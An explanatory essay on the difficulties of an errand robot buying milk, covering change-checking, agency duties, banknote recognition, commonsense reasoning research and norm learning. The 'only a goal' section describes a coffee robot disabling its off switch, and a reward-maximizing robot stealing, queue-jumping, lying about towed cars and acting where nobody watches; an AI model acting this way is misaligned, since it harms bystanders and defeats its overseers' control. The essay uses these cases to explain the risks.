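Dropping the change in a donation box gives it away, just as saying "keep the change" does. A clerk might ask the robot to round up to $4 for charity, and many people would find it awkward to refuse. The robot should still say no unless the sender has allowed it.

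### Checking what comes back

The robot should count the change before it leaves the counter. Once the robot is outside, the shop can't easily tell whether the clerk made a mistake or the robot dropped a bill. Many cashiers leave the customer's bill in view until they have given the change, in case of a disagreement about which bill it was.

An incorrect amount often shows what went wrong:

| Change for $10 | Likely explanation | What the robot should do |
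|---|---|---|
| $6.53 | Exact change | Go home |
| $6.55 | Clerk rounded to the nearest nickel | Go home |
| $6.50 | Clerk rounded the wrong way, or miscounted | Mention the three cents, or let it go |
| $6.03 | Till charged $3.97 | Ask about the price |
| $5.53 | A $1 bill is missing | Ask the clerk to count again |
| $1.53 | Clerk took the $10 bill for a $5 | Say that it was a $10 |
| $16.53 | Clerk took the $10 bill for a $20 | Give $10 back |

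The receipt can help the robot check its change, because it often shows how much cash the clerk entered. The Treasury suggests that tills also print any rounding. If the receipt shows a price of $3.47, two cents off for rounding, and $10 in cash, the robot can work out that its change should be $6.55, not $6.53.

#### Too little

If the change is short, the shop still owes the sender money. The robot should say how much it gave, how much it got back and how much is missing, without accusing anyone, because most mistakes are innocent and the robot may have misread a coin. It could hold out the change so that the clerk can count it too.

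Most senders would want the robot to ask about a missing $5, but few would want it to argue over three cents while people wait. The sender can choose the smallest shortage worth mentioning, because it is the sender's money. When the robot gets home, it should report any shortage it didn't mention to the clerk. One missing nickel is probably an accident, but a clerk who keeps a nickel on every trip may be doing it on purpose.

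#### Too much

The extra $10 in $16.53 belongs to the shop. The clerk never meant to give it away, so the robot should return it at once. In English law, a person who knowingly keeps money handed over by mistake may be guilty of theft. The sender can tell the robot to ignore a small shortfall, but can't give it permission to keep the shop's $10.

An engineer could easily miss the case where the clerk gives too much change. A robot that checks only that it has received at least $6.53 will accept $16.53. If its designers reward it for bringing home as much money as possible, it will learn to favor such mistakes. The clerk, unaware of the error, won't object. So the robot needs to check for both too little and too much change, and to treat an extra $10 differently from the two extra cents that come from lawful rounding.

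If the robot finds the mistake only after it gets home, it should tell the sender, who can then contact the shop.

#### Whose change is it?

The sender owned the $10, so the change is the sender's too. Going to the shop doesn't entitle the robot to any of it. The same is true of a person running the errand, under agency law, which applies when one person (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal). The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third: Agency* summarises the US rules. Unless the two have agreed otherwise, an agent must keep the principal's property separate from anyone else's, must not make it look like the agent's own, and must account for money received and spent.

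A neighbour who buys the milk therefore has to bring back the $6.53 in change or explain where it went. She may keep it if the sender says "get yourself something with the change", but not if the sender merely forgets to ask for it.

A robot can't owe legal duties, but an agent's duties would make a good specification for a robot's behavior. If the robot shops for several people, it should keep each person's money in a separate pouch, or at least in separate records. When it comes home with the milk, it should return the change and the receipt and report something like "$10.00 received, $3.45 spent, $6.55 returned". If a company runs the robot as a shopping service, the company may be the sender's agent and have these duties.

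### Can a machine tell what money it is holding?

Much of the research on recognising cash with a camera is for people with little or no sight. They need to know what a note is worth, but can hold it in front of the camera themselves.

*VisionAId* (2026) describes a phone app that counts Romanian banknotes one at a time. The notes are similar in size and hard to tell apart by touch. The app accepts a note only when it gets the same result from three camera images in a row, and it waits for three images without a note before counting another. Otherwise it might add a note because of a single bad image, or count one note twice.

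The developer took the photographs for the app himself, because no public collection of current Romanian notes existed. In his first version, every picture of the 500-leu note ended up in the training set, so he had none left to test whether the app could recognise it. The final version had 16 test pictures of the note, but even a perfect score on those would be consistent with an error rate as high as 17%.

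Published accuracy figures vary widely. *Real-Time Currency Detection and Voice Feedback for Visually Impaired Individuals* (2025) reviews earlier systems, including one by Han and Kim that reached 100% for recognising banknotes and detecting counterfeits, and IPCRNet, which reached 96.75%. A system covered in *Money Recognition for the Visually Impaired* (2025) detected notes with 66.67% accuracy and coins with 69.70%. The systems were tested on different currencies and pictures, so we can't tell from these figures which is best. Coins seem to be harder in at least some cases. The review describes one system that did slightly worse on smaller coins because of their size and shiny surfaces.

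Even a small error rate per coin or bill adds up over a handful of change. If the robot recognised each piece with 96.75% accuracy, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all seven pieces of the $6.53 right about 79% of the time, and all five pieces of $6.55 about 85% of the time. The robot can catch some mistakes because it knows roughly what total to expect. If it reads a dime as a penny, the sum will be nine cents short, and it can look again before telling the clerk that the change is wrong.

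Reading the number on a bill doesn't show that the bill is genuine or that a shop will take it. In *Quantitative Currency Evaluation in Low-Resource Settings through Pattern Analysis*, Ovi, Hossain and Biswas (2025) criticise existing systems for usually ignoring damage and forgery. Their system has separate parts to identify the denomination, measure how badly the note is damaged, and look for signs of forgery by comparing features of the note with stored templates. A robot might need all three, since a torn $5 bill in its change is still worth $5 but the next shop may refuse it.

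An errand robot could check coins the way vending machines have for decades, by making each coin roll past sensors that measure properties such as its size and metal. This would probably work better than photographing a pile of coins, but the device would need updating when the coins changed. For example, the Senate's version of the Common Cents Act would allow a new nickel made of zinc with a nickel coating, weighing between 4 and 6 grams, while the present one weighs 5. The bill would require the Treasury to limit the effect on coin machines as far as practicable.

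The robot also has to collect its change. A dime is only 1.35 millimetres thick, so a simple gripper can't easily pick one up off a flat counter. The robot could slide the coin to the edge first, as people often do, but it would be easier to hold out a cup and ask the clerk to drop the change in. The bag in the Stanford coffee run avoided the problem in much the same way. The robot could then tip the coins into its own coin sorter and count them before leaving the counter.

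### Would a card be easier?

A robot can usually avoid cash by paying with a card or a phone app, so it has no notes or coins to recognise or count. Americans make most of their payments this way. According to the St. Louis Fed, people aged 55 and over used cash for 19% of their transactions, and those aged 18 to 24 for 10%.

The robot still needs to check the price when it pays by card. If the till charges $34.70 for the milk, a card payment may go through, whereas a robot with only a $10 bill couldn't pay. Cash limits the robot's spending to the amount it carries. A sender who uses a card has to set the limit some other way, for example by giving the robot a prepaid card with $10 on it.

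A spending limit isn't always enough. A robot could stay within $10 and still buy two cartons, or pay twice because the first payment was slow to go through. The sender might also limit the robot to one purchase, or to certain shops, and ask it to call before spending more than, say, $5. On some payment terminals, the robot would have to choose a tip before it could finish paying, so it also needs an instruction about tipping.

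The receipt is still useful when the robot pays by card, because the card statement may show only the shop's name and the total, so the sender can't tell from it whether the robot bought whole milk or something else. The robot should also check that the payment has gone through before it leaves, because the shop still owns the milk if the card was declined.

The shop can usually refund a card payment to the same card, so the robot has no money to carry, but it may need the card and the receipt. For cash refunds, the Treasury leaves the policy to each business and says that a shop without pennies should round the refund fairly and openly. In both cases, the refund belongs to the person who sent the robot, even if the robot bought the wrong item.

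Some shops take only cash, and card systems sometimes fail. A robot with a card and a $10 bill could deal with either problem, but it would need to know whether to try the card or the cash first. It could also use both a card and cash for one purchase. If it paid $2 of a $3.47 purchase with a gift card, it would owe $1.47 in cash. Mayer Brown reports that Washington State's law limits rounding to the cash part of such a payment, so the shop could round the $1.47 down to $1.45. Under the Treasury's earlier guidance, shops can settle split payments to the exact cent. The robot should accept either amount, since the difference is two cents.

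## Can the rules be written down?

Rounding to the nearest nickel is an unusually easy rule to give a robot because Congress wrote it down. Most other rules in a shop are unwritten. An engineer who wants to program them might start with joining the end of the line, which seems simple.

The rule is wrong if the line is for lottery tickets, or if the till takes only customers with baskets and the robot is pushing a trolley. It is also wrong if the clerk is about to close the till and has asked the last customer to let nobody queue behind him. If the clerk has given the robot $5.53 in change instead of $6.53, it can go straight back to her without queuing again, though it should let her finish with the customer she is serving. Some exceptions have exceptions too. On a quiet morning, the clerk at the baskets-only till may wave over someone with a trolley. By the end of the day the engineer has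 several pages of rules about where to stand, but still no rule for leaving the line if there is a fire.

This experience suggests an argument:

1. Everyday rules have exceptions.
2. Nobody can list all the exceptions in advance.
3. To recognise an exception that isn't on the list, the robot needs the same understanding that the engineer wanted the rule to replace.
4. So a finite list of rules is not enough to make a robot behave as a sensible person would.

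Hardly anyone disputes that everyday rules have exceptions. "Don't steal" has none only because "steal" already means taking something wrongly. The robot would still face difficult cases when deciding what counts as stealing, such as whether it includes taking a cube of cheese from a tray.

### Bridges, leaks and sea monsters

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gave the best-known reason for thinking that the exceptions have no end. *Missionaries and Cannibals* (McCarthy, 1996), a web version of part of a 1980 paper, discusses an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that holds two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals will eat the missionaries. A program can solve this easily once someone has reduced each stage to the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank,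 so that the puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. McCarthy wanted to know how a program could get from the English puzzle to those three numbers by itself.

He imagines giving the puzzle to a man who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. You protest that the puzzle has no bridge in it, and he replies that nobody said there wasn't one. If you rule out bridges, he proposes a helicopter and then a winged horse. When you give up and tell him the solution, he objects that the boat may leak or have no oars, and then that a sea monster may swallow it.

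An action succeeds only under certain conditions, and however many of them someone lists, someone else can think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. A rowing boat, for example, needs oars that are unbroken and fit the rowlocks. Similarly, a robot can buy milk only if the shop is open, the till is working, the clerk hasn't locked up for a five-minute break, and the fridge door opens.

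A complete list of rules is possible in principle for a robot with a digital camera. A camera with a million pixels and 256 shades of grey can produce only a finite number of pictures, and therefore of hour-long films, so a table could give the right movement for each film. But nobody could write that table, because the number of possible single pictures alone has more than two million digits. The qualification problem concerns lists that people could actually write, since only those are useful to an engineer.

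### Rules that leave room for exceptions

McCarthy's own answer was a kind of default rule. People know that a boat will get them across a river unless something is wrong with it or something else prevents them from using it. They then assume that there is no such obstacle unless they have a reason to think otherwise. He called his formal version of this assumption circumscription. In a notation that he adopted later, a rule about tills might look like this:

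Open(*t*) ∧ ¬Abnormal(*t*) → Serves(*t*)

Suppose a robot has a rule that if a till is open and nothing about it is abnormal, the clerk there will serve anyone who joins the line. If the robot knows only that till 2 is open, it can't use ordinary logic to conclude that it will be served there, because it can't prove that nothing is wrong. Circumscription lets it assume that a till is normal unless its facts imply otherwise, so it concludes that it can queue at till 2. If it then learns that the till is closing, and it has a rule that closing tills are abnormal, it withdraws the conclusion.

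Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic. In ordinary logic, a conclusion still follows when more facts are added, but here a new fact can cancel it. Davis and Marcus give an example in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*. A program that assumes birds can fly will conclude that a robin can, but an entry for penguins can cancel the assumption for them.

This improves on the engineer's list because she no longer has to write every exception into the rule, and the robot doesn't have to check for every possible exception before each step. But it still has to recognise an abnormality when it meets one. If nobody has told it that a closing till is abnormal, it will record that the clerk is cashing up as just another fact about the shop, and join the queue.

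Default rules can also conflict. Suppose the robot has one default that customers wait their turn and another that customers do what the clerk asks, and the clerk beckons it ahead of three people in the queue. Programmers often give priority to the more specific rule, so a rule that penguins don't fly overrides a rule that birds do. That doesn't help here, because neither rule is a special case of the other. A person would try to guess why the clerk was beckoning. She might think, for example, that the robot has come to repair the freezer.

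In 2015, Davis and Marcus thought researchers were not very close to a comprehensive account of such reasoning. People use default assumptions, but they also reason from similar cases, typical cases and the absence of information. Nobody had found out how to do all of this acceptably well, or how to combine the methods.

Some of McCarthy's critics wanted to use probabilities instead, so that a program could ignore a bridge because it is unlikely. McCarthy replied that people settle on the ordinary reading of the puzzle before they think of bridges or sea monsters, let alone consider how likely they are. A robot could reserve a 2% probability for "something else is wrong" as a reminder to be careful, but it still wouldn't know what to look for.

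McCarthy was also more cautious about real life than about puzzles. Someone who sets a puzzle expects the solver to assume that nothing outside it matters. But if six such people came up to you beside a real river, he thought, you would treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis. In *Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1996), he adds that a cautious program could look for more facts before acting. For a robot entering a shop, this may only mean looking around for a few seconds before joining a line.

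### What Garfinkel's students did

The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel reached a similar view by studying people. He asked students to write down a conversation and, beside it, what the speakers had understood by it. One conversation in his *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967) begins with a husband telling his wife that Dana put a penny in a parking meter without being lifted up. She asks whether he took Dana to the record store. The notes beside these two remarks are several times as long as the remarks themselves. Dana is the couple's four-year-old son, he was on his way home from nursery school, and he had never been able to reach the meter before. The wife inferred from the penny that they had stopped somewhere.

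Elsewhere in the book, Garfinkel describes asking students for fuller and clearer notes until they complained that the task was impossible. Everything they added also needed explaining. He concluded that any set of instructions is incomplete, however carefully someone writes it.

People manage anyway, Garfinkel argued, because they rely on an unstated "et cetera" clause. *Using Breach Experiments to Explore Price Setting in Everyday Economic Locations* (Neyland, Gasparin and Siu, 2019) describes this clause as a way for people to get on with what they are doing while accepting that they could always ask more questions. Garfinkel argued about the idea with Harvey Sacks, a pioneer in the study of conversation, at a recorded meeting that *Sacks and Garfinkel, Early On* (Burns, 2025) dates to about 1963 or 1964. Sacks had written that anyone can extend a description indefinitely, so any description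 can seem either far from complete or close to it. Both men denied that rules alone determine what people do. Someone still has to decide each time whether a rule applies and what following it would involve.

To show how much people depend on this, Garfinkel had students ask people they knew to explain ordinary remarks. Twenty-three students reported 25 such conversations. One asked a woman what she meant by saying that she'd had a flat tire, and she answered angrily that a flat tire is a flat tire. Another asked her husband what he meant by saying that old movies all have the same iron bedsteads, and he ended up telling her to drop dead. When a friend asked a third student how he was, the student asked whether he meant his health, finances, school work or peace of mind. The friend went red and said that he had only been trying to be polite.

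Garfinkel chose these excerpts from the students' own reports as typical, so although they don't show how often people lose their temper, they show that people can take a request for clarification as an insult when they think the meaning is obvious. This limits how far a robot can make up for missing rules by asking. A customer won't mind being asked "Is this yours?", but a sender who had to explain what "a carton" meant would soon stop sending the robot and buy the milk in person.

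#### Bargaining where nobody bargains

In another exercise, Garfinkel told 68 of the students to break a rule of shopping by offering less than $2 for a $2 item in a shop with fixed prices. Another 67 had to try this six times, three times for something under $2 and three for something over $50. Neyland and colleagues report that the first attempt was hard, but that students who had to repeat it found it easier as they went on. *Bargaining on Street-markets as "Experiment in Miniature"* (2024) reports that many said afterwards that they had got a bargain and would keep asking for one.

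So the rule against haggling was weaker than the students had supposed, and they hadn't known because they had never tried haggling. Garfinkel used the result to criticize sociologists who treat people as "cultural dopes" who only follow the rules they have absorbed. Customers may pay the marked price partly to avoid an awkward scene. The sociologist Michael Lynch offers a more conservative reading, in which people normally pay the marked price but might bargain in exceptional situations.

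On either reading, adults don't seem to know a complete list of exceptions. If they did, these students would have known beforehand that a shop may accept less than its asking price. But not knowing this does a customer little harm, since a robot that never haggles can still buy the milk for $3.47.

In other places the usual rule is to bargain. Neyland and colleagues ran stalls at a flea market in Copenhagen and a car boot sale in Oxford, left the prices off, and asked customers what the things were worth. In Copenhagen, customers walked away. One explained that the seller has to set a price before the two sides negotiate. Some may just have disliked taking part in a study, but when the seller started naming prices, people became willing to bargain and to talk about it. A man interested in two vintage milk bottles said that 20 kroner was too low, 100 was too much and 50 was right, and that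 you would never offer 37.5. A robot sent there to buy a milk bottle with only the rule "pay the price on the label" might find no label.

### A script for eating out

Garfinkel doubted that rules could replace this kind of understanding, but in the 1970s some AI researchers tried to program part of it. In a 1977 book, the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson proposed that people store what they know about familiar situations as scripts, which set out the roles and the order of the steps. Their best-known script is for a restaurant, and the milk errand would fit the same form.

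| Part of the script | Restaurant | Milk errand |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner | Customer, clerk, shop owner |
| Objects | Tables, menu, food, bill, money | Shelves, carton, till, money, receipt |
| At the start | Customer is hungry and has money | Sender wants milk, robot has $10 |
| Steps | Enter, order, eat, leave | Enter, choose, queue, pay, leave |
| At the end | Customer is full and has less money, owner has more | Sender has milk and less money, shop has more |

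A script lets a program fill in what a storyteller leaves out. If John goes to a restaurant in a story, orders a hamburger, pays and leaves, the program infers that he ate the hamburger, because in the script the customer eats between ordering and leaving. It can also infer that somebody cooked it. Schank's group at Yale built a program called SAM that answered questions about such stories and could retell them with the missing steps added.

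Schank and Abelson also allowed for things going wrong. If the kitchen has run out of what the customer wants, the restaurant script has one path on which he orders something else and another on which he leaves without paying. A robot with a similar script could cope with a shop that had no whole milk. But somebody has to write each path by hand, and would have to write another for a customer who finds a wallet under the table.

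The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, objected that a program with such a script doesn't understand restaurants. Anyone who does can say whether the waitress was wearing clothes, whether she walked to the table forwards or backwards, and whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear. If the program can't answer these questions, Dreyfus argued, its correct answers about the hamburger start to look like tricks. Schank could have added these facts to the script, but Dreyfus could then have asked about others that were still missing.

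He also thought that facts were the wrong thing to collect, because people find their way around a restaurant mainly through skills and bodily experience that they have never put into statements. His questions show that the script lacked some facts, and they support the claim that nobody could write down everything in advance. They don't establish his view about skills, and programs that have learned from large amounts of text now answer such questions easily.

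### Forty years of Cyc

Douglas Lenat drew the opposite conclusion from such failures, that if programs lacked facts, people should write more of them down. In 1984 he started Cyc, whose name comes from "encyclopedia". According to Davis and Marcus, he first planned to encode 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, together with everything a reader must already know to understand them. He expected the project to take ten years.

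By 2012 the public version of Cyc contained 239,000 concepts and just over two million facts, most of them about which categories things belong to. A version for researchers had 500,000 concepts and five million facts. People have reported using Cyc successfully to improve web searches, answer questions and analyse intelligence.

Davis and Marcus nevertheless found it very hard to tell what Cyc had achieved. Its developers had published little for a project of that size, and no systematic evaluation. The developers seemed to have dropped the 400 articles early on without saying so. Outside scientists who tried the research version complained that it divided its knowledge into more than 20,000 compartments, nested 50 levels deep in some subjects. Davis and Marcus judged that Cyc had influenced AI research much less than Wikipedia had.

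More recent opinion is divided. In a 2023 paper, Lenat and Marcus argued that explicit reasoning like Cyc's could make language models more trustworthy. Yuxi Liu subtitled a 2025 essay on Cyc "Obituary for the greatest monument to logical AGI" and put the effort at about 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Nobody who has tried to list everyday knowledge seems to have come near the end, but Cyc's history doesn't prove that the list is endless, because Cyc may have failed to spread partly because it was hard to use and its owners kept most of it private.

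Davis and Marcus suggest that so many facts might help so little because a few situations come up constantly, while a vast number of others are each very rare. A robot waiter should not pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach in it, but few writers mention this and few waiters need to know it. An engineer's first rules therefore bring rapid progress, and each later rule brings less.

### A meal on a tray

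A formal account must cover a lot even when the task is short and dull. *Eating on an Airplane* (Bell, 1998) set researchers the problem of a humanoid robot in economy class that has to "eat" its packaged meal as the other passengers do, by moving food and drink to its mouth.

The robot has to keep its elbows close to its chest. The tray takes up nearly the whole table, so the robot must keep moving containers to reach the one it wants, and every lid and wrapper has to stay on the tray or the table. It eats the courses in order, drinks water in between, and may use its fingers for asparagus but not for chicken. If it needs something sharp to tear the plastic, it can use its keys, which are either in its trouser pocket or in the bag on the floor. It may want the cheese but give up because it can't open the packet.

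Davis (1990), in *Commonsense Reasoning*, sets three requirements for a formal account of this kind. It must describe everything relevant, which on the plane includes shapes, positions, wishes, beliefs and table manners. It must express incomplete knowledge, such as that the keys are in one of two places. And a computer must be able to draw useful conclusions from it in a practical amount of time. Davis considers incomplete knowledge the greatest difference from the rest of computer science, where programmers can usually assume that a program has nearly all the information it needs.

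Bell invited people to start with only part of the problem, at a fairly abstract level. His description is careful but has no rule against eating the next passenger's bread roll. Most readers probably assume that rule without noticing that it is missing.

### Why most trips might still go well

Davis explains that researchers often begin with a microworld, a small, self-contained part of the world, and ignore nearly everything outside it. A supermarket is already fairly close to being one, because its owners want strangers to be able to buy things without training. They put up barriers to show where the queue goes, label the shelves and lock the doors that customers shouldn't open.

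Fixed prices also make shopping easier. In an ordinary shop, a robot only has to compare a price such as $3.47 with the most it may spend. When one of Neyland's co-authors haggled for a cardigan at Silk Street market in Beijing, she expected the trader's first price to be four to 12 times what she would finally pay. She also had to decide when to walk away, how far and how fast, because a trader who stops running after you has supposedly reached a fair price.

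Newcomers also manage with very few rules. A tourist who can't read the signs can usually buy milk on her first day by copying the other customers, holding out some money and apologising when necessary. This is evidence against the claim that recognising a new exception takes full understanding. It may be enough to notice that something is odd, stop, and get help from somebody who does understand. But the tourist already knows most of what she needs from home and has only the local differences to learn. She would know to leave the queue if there were a fire, while a robot might not recognise that the fire was unusual.

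A robot with imperfect rules could still be useful. If it shops once a day and its rules cover 98% of trips, it will meet something they don't cover about seven times a year. If it notices nine out of ten of these cases and asks for help, it will make a mistake less than once a year. The argument from exceptions shows that a list of rules can't make the robot as sensible as a person in every case. But a list may be good enough for buying milk if the robot can usually tell when its rules don't cover a situation and its remaining mistakes are small.

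### What if the robot has only a goal?

It would be dangerous to avoid listing exceptions by giving the robot only a goal and letting it work out how to achieve it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has explained why with a similar errand, in which a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to disable its own off switch because, as he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In a 2017 talk he added that it might also taser the other people in Starbucks in case they interfered. The robot only has to be able to work out what could keep it from the coffee to act this way, even if it feels no malice or fear of death.

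A robot whose only goal is "get the milk" has no reason to wait its turn or to pay. Suppose it scores 100 points for bringing the milk home and loses one point for every minute it takes. An honest trip of 20 minutes scores 80. If jumping the queue saves five minutes, the score rises to 85, and leaving without paying may save one more minute. Stealing a carton from a neighbour's doorstep would take two minutes and score 98.

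As Russell has described, when a machine pursues a goal that depends on only some of the things it can affect, it will often push the others to extremes. This robot's goal depends only on getting milk and how long it takes, so the robot will sacrifice any amount of the shop's money or other people's patience to save a minute.

The engineer can take points off for bad behaviour, say 50 for pushing in and 1,000 for leaving the shop without paying, but she is then writing a list again, and the robot is searching for plans the list doesn't cover. With these penalties, an honest trip scores higher than pushing in or leaving without paying, but not higher than taking the item from a neighbour's doorstep, which isn't in the shop. If she adds a penalty for that, the robot could still clear the queue by falsely announcing that somebody is towing the customers' cars.

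Her penalties also need exceptions, because a robot that loses 50 points for going ahead of anyone will refuse a customer's offer to let it through. A penalty can be too large as well. Suppose she sets the penalty for not paying at a million points, to be safe, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the till will fail to register a payment. The expected loss is 1,000 points, ten times what the milk is worth, so the robot will stay at home.

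If she penalised the robot for changing anything, she would also penalise it for buying milk, which leaves the shop with one carton fewer, the sender with less money, and the people further back in the queue waiting a minute longer. AI safety researchers have studied more careful versions of this penalty. The robot would have to know which changes people mind, which she had hoped not to have to explain. She couldn't just penalise complaints either, because many people say nothing when someone pushes in, and the robot would be penalised least if it shopped where nobody was looking.

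Russell proposes leaving the robot uncertain about what people want. It would then have a reason to watch them, ask questions, and let them switch it off.

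## Can a robot learn the rules by reading, watching and asking?

A robot that starts out uncertain about what people want, as Russell proposes, can find out by reading some of the many things people have written about shops, watching customers who know the rules, and asking them short questions, which most will answer. These sources don't give the robot a complete set of rules, because writers leave out what their readers already know and customers follow rules without explaining them.

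### What nobody bothers to write down

People who write about a queue are usually complaining that somebody pushed in, and few write about the times when everyone waited and paid. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term "reporting bias" for this mismatch between what happens and what people write about. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" occurred almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims, extracted 31,168 instances of the claim that a person may be late and only 14 of the claim that a person may be on time.

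Gordon and Van Durme explain this partly by Grice's maxim of Quantity, since people leave out what their readers can work out. People also prefer to write about things that interest others. In one of Gordon and Van Durme's examples, nobody says "I paid for the book and then I owned it", because the second half follows from the first. So people seldom state the rule that matters most to the milk errand, which is that paying for something makes it yours.

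A program that takes text at face value can reach odd conclusions. According to Lenat, Cyc once concluded that everybody born before 1900 was famous, because it had facts only about famous people from that time.

The missing knowledge often turns up indirectly, though. "I forgot the money to buy groceries" implies that people buy groceries with money, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. With social rules, reporting bias may help. A robot could learn more from a furious online review about a queue jumper than from a week of watching orderly queues, because the review contains the rule, the violation and the reaction of the people behind him.

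A language model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, and indirect clues like these help it do this. If a customer in a story reaches the till and finds that her wallet is at home, a model will predict the rest of the story better if it has learned that customers must pay. Nobody has to tell the model which sentences to learn this from.

In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked language models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier studies had found that small models such as GPT-2 exaggerated reporting bias, but Liu and colleagues concluded that much larger ones could overcome some kinds of it. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes models as overcoming the bias only to some extent, and finds that the bias makes it harder for them to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. People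 have the same problem when they depend on what others say. For example, blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals match the patchy information in sighted people's speech.

A robot also has to connect what it has learned from text with what its camera records, and people who write captions leave things out too. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, searched the text used to train several vision-language models. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion images, describe where things are in relation to each other. Captions also rarely give a number, mention what happened before or after, or say that something is absent. A photograph of a supermarket till might be captioned "Saturday morning chaos!", but hardly anyone would add that the woman on the right isn't in the queue.

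The paper's title claims more than its results support. On questions about where things were, the largest of five OpenCLIP models, which match pictures with captions, did no better than the smallest, and both were close to guessing. But the larger of two LLaVA-1.5 models scored 61.7% on the same questions, while the smaller scored only 37.6%. Some commercial models from 2024 scored over 95%, though their developers have not published what they trained them on. Even the best model got only 64.7% of questions about what was absent right.

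Kamath and colleagues' most useful finding for an engineer is that people will supply the missing knowledge when asked. When paid participants followed the instructions from an older captioning project, two captions in 100 mentioned something absent. When the researchers asked for such details, 52 in 100 did. Asking only for numbers and positions produced very few captions about absence or time. So an engineer collecting captioned pictures of queues to train a robot would have to think to ask the caption writers who isn't in line.

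### From text to a moving robot

Google's SayCan, from 2022, was an early attempt to let a robot act on what a language model had learned from text. The model rated how useful each of the robot's skills would be for an instruction, and a second system estimated how likely each skill was to work at that moment. The robot then used the skill with the highest combined score. Other researchers paid people to write down social rules. Social Chemistry 101, from 2020, contains about 292,000 rules of thumb for everyday situations. Having people write the rules down avoids reporting bias, but a robot in a shop would still have to recognise which rules applied.

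Some newer systems instead give a vision-language model a picture of the scene and have it choose what to do. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the robot first plans three to six routes that avoid obstacles and the places where people will probably walk in the next 2.4 seconds. It draws these routes on its camera image, and the model picks the one that would disturb people least. GPT-4o did this well but was too slow for a moving robot, so the researchers trained a much smaller model on GPT-4o's choices and reasons for 4,851 images.

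When tested in four situations, a four-legged robot using the smaller model never entered an area that people were using together, and it spent less time in anyone's personal space than robots using other methods. The model, which Fang and colleagues describe as a proxy for the average person, learned from GPT-4o's choices, so it will probably repeat any mistakes GPT-4o made about what annoys people.

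*SocialNav* (2025) also builds on a vision-language model and adds a training stage that rewards the robot for routes that follow social norms. Someone has to decide which routes earn the reward, so part of the problem of writing down the rules returns.

The review *Large language model-based task planning for service robots* (2025) warns that a model's false statements accumulate as the plan gets longer. If a model got each step right 98% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get a whole ten-step errand right only about 82% of the time.

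### Fifty customers with cards

A robot can also learn by watching people in the shop. Suppose it sees fifty customers in a row pay by card. It has only a $10 bill, so it needs to know whether the shop refuses cash or these customers just prefer cards.

If a robot sees fifty customers in a row pay by card, this is stronger evidence that the shop refuses cash when more customers prefer to pay cash. In a shop that accepts both, fifty card payments in a row would happen only about 0.5% of the time if one customer in ten prefers cash (0.9⁵⁰), but 36% of the time if one in fifty does (0.98⁵⁰). If the robot starts with a 10% probability that the shop refuses cash, Bayes' rule raises this to 96% in the first case but only to 23% in the second. The robot can't observe what customers would have preferred, so it may have no good way to choose between these figures.

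All fifty customers were also human. This doesn't show that the shop forbids robots, though it might.

A robot can learn more about a shop's rules from one customer who does something inconvenient than from fifty who don't. Someone who counts out her coins, looks at the till, puts the coins away and gets out a card has probably just read a sign saying the shop doesn't take cash. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes software agents that learn from this kind of behaviour. The agents gather apples for points in a simulated world while a nearby river slowly gets dirtier. The dirtier the river, the more slowly the apples grow back.

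Some possible rules are prohibitions, such as not picking apples in another agent's territory. Others are obligations, such as requiring agents in the role of cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted. A newcomer assumes that the others may all be following the same rules and otherwise do whatever earns them the most points. It then compares how likely their moves would be with and without each rule. If an agent walks round a tree full of apples, a rule against picking those apples becomes more probable. The newcomer can then obey every rule whose probability is above a threshold.

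Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that their agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn norms by trial and error from punishments. The rules also lasted when newcomers replaced experienced agents. But these newcomers could see everything the others did and had a reasonably accurate model of what they wanted. The programmers had also supplied the terms for expressing rules. A robot in a shop would have to guess why a customer put her coins away, and could miss the right explanation if nobody had given it the concept of a broken cash drawer.

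### What an objection adds

If everyone waits in line, the robot can't see what happens to a person who doesn't, so it can't tell whether waiting is a norm or a habit. Most customers might also turn right when they come in, but nobody would mind if the robot turned left. An objection shows that people care about a rule. It can also show where the rule stops applying, as when a clerk tells someone that a till is for baskets only.

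*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that learn from every punishment given or received in their group. Each agent learns to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved. It also has a motive to punish what the group disapproves of, which helps beneficial norms become established in the simulation. Most people who send a robot to a shop would probably want it to learn from other people's scoldings but not scold anyone itself.

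A robot should be able to learn a rule by watching others break it, without having to break it itself. *NormGym* (2026) suggests that agents based on language models are still poor at this. The agents had to work out hidden norms while interacting with others. Their beliefs improved most after they broke a norm themselves, less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. One agent kept a wrong belief through 173 moves by others that contradicted it, and gave it up only after its own violation. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on a combination of watching others and making their own mistakes.

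A robot that learned like these agents would have to push into queues to find out that it shouldn't. Even that might not work, because the people in Milgram's queues often let an intruder in without a word.

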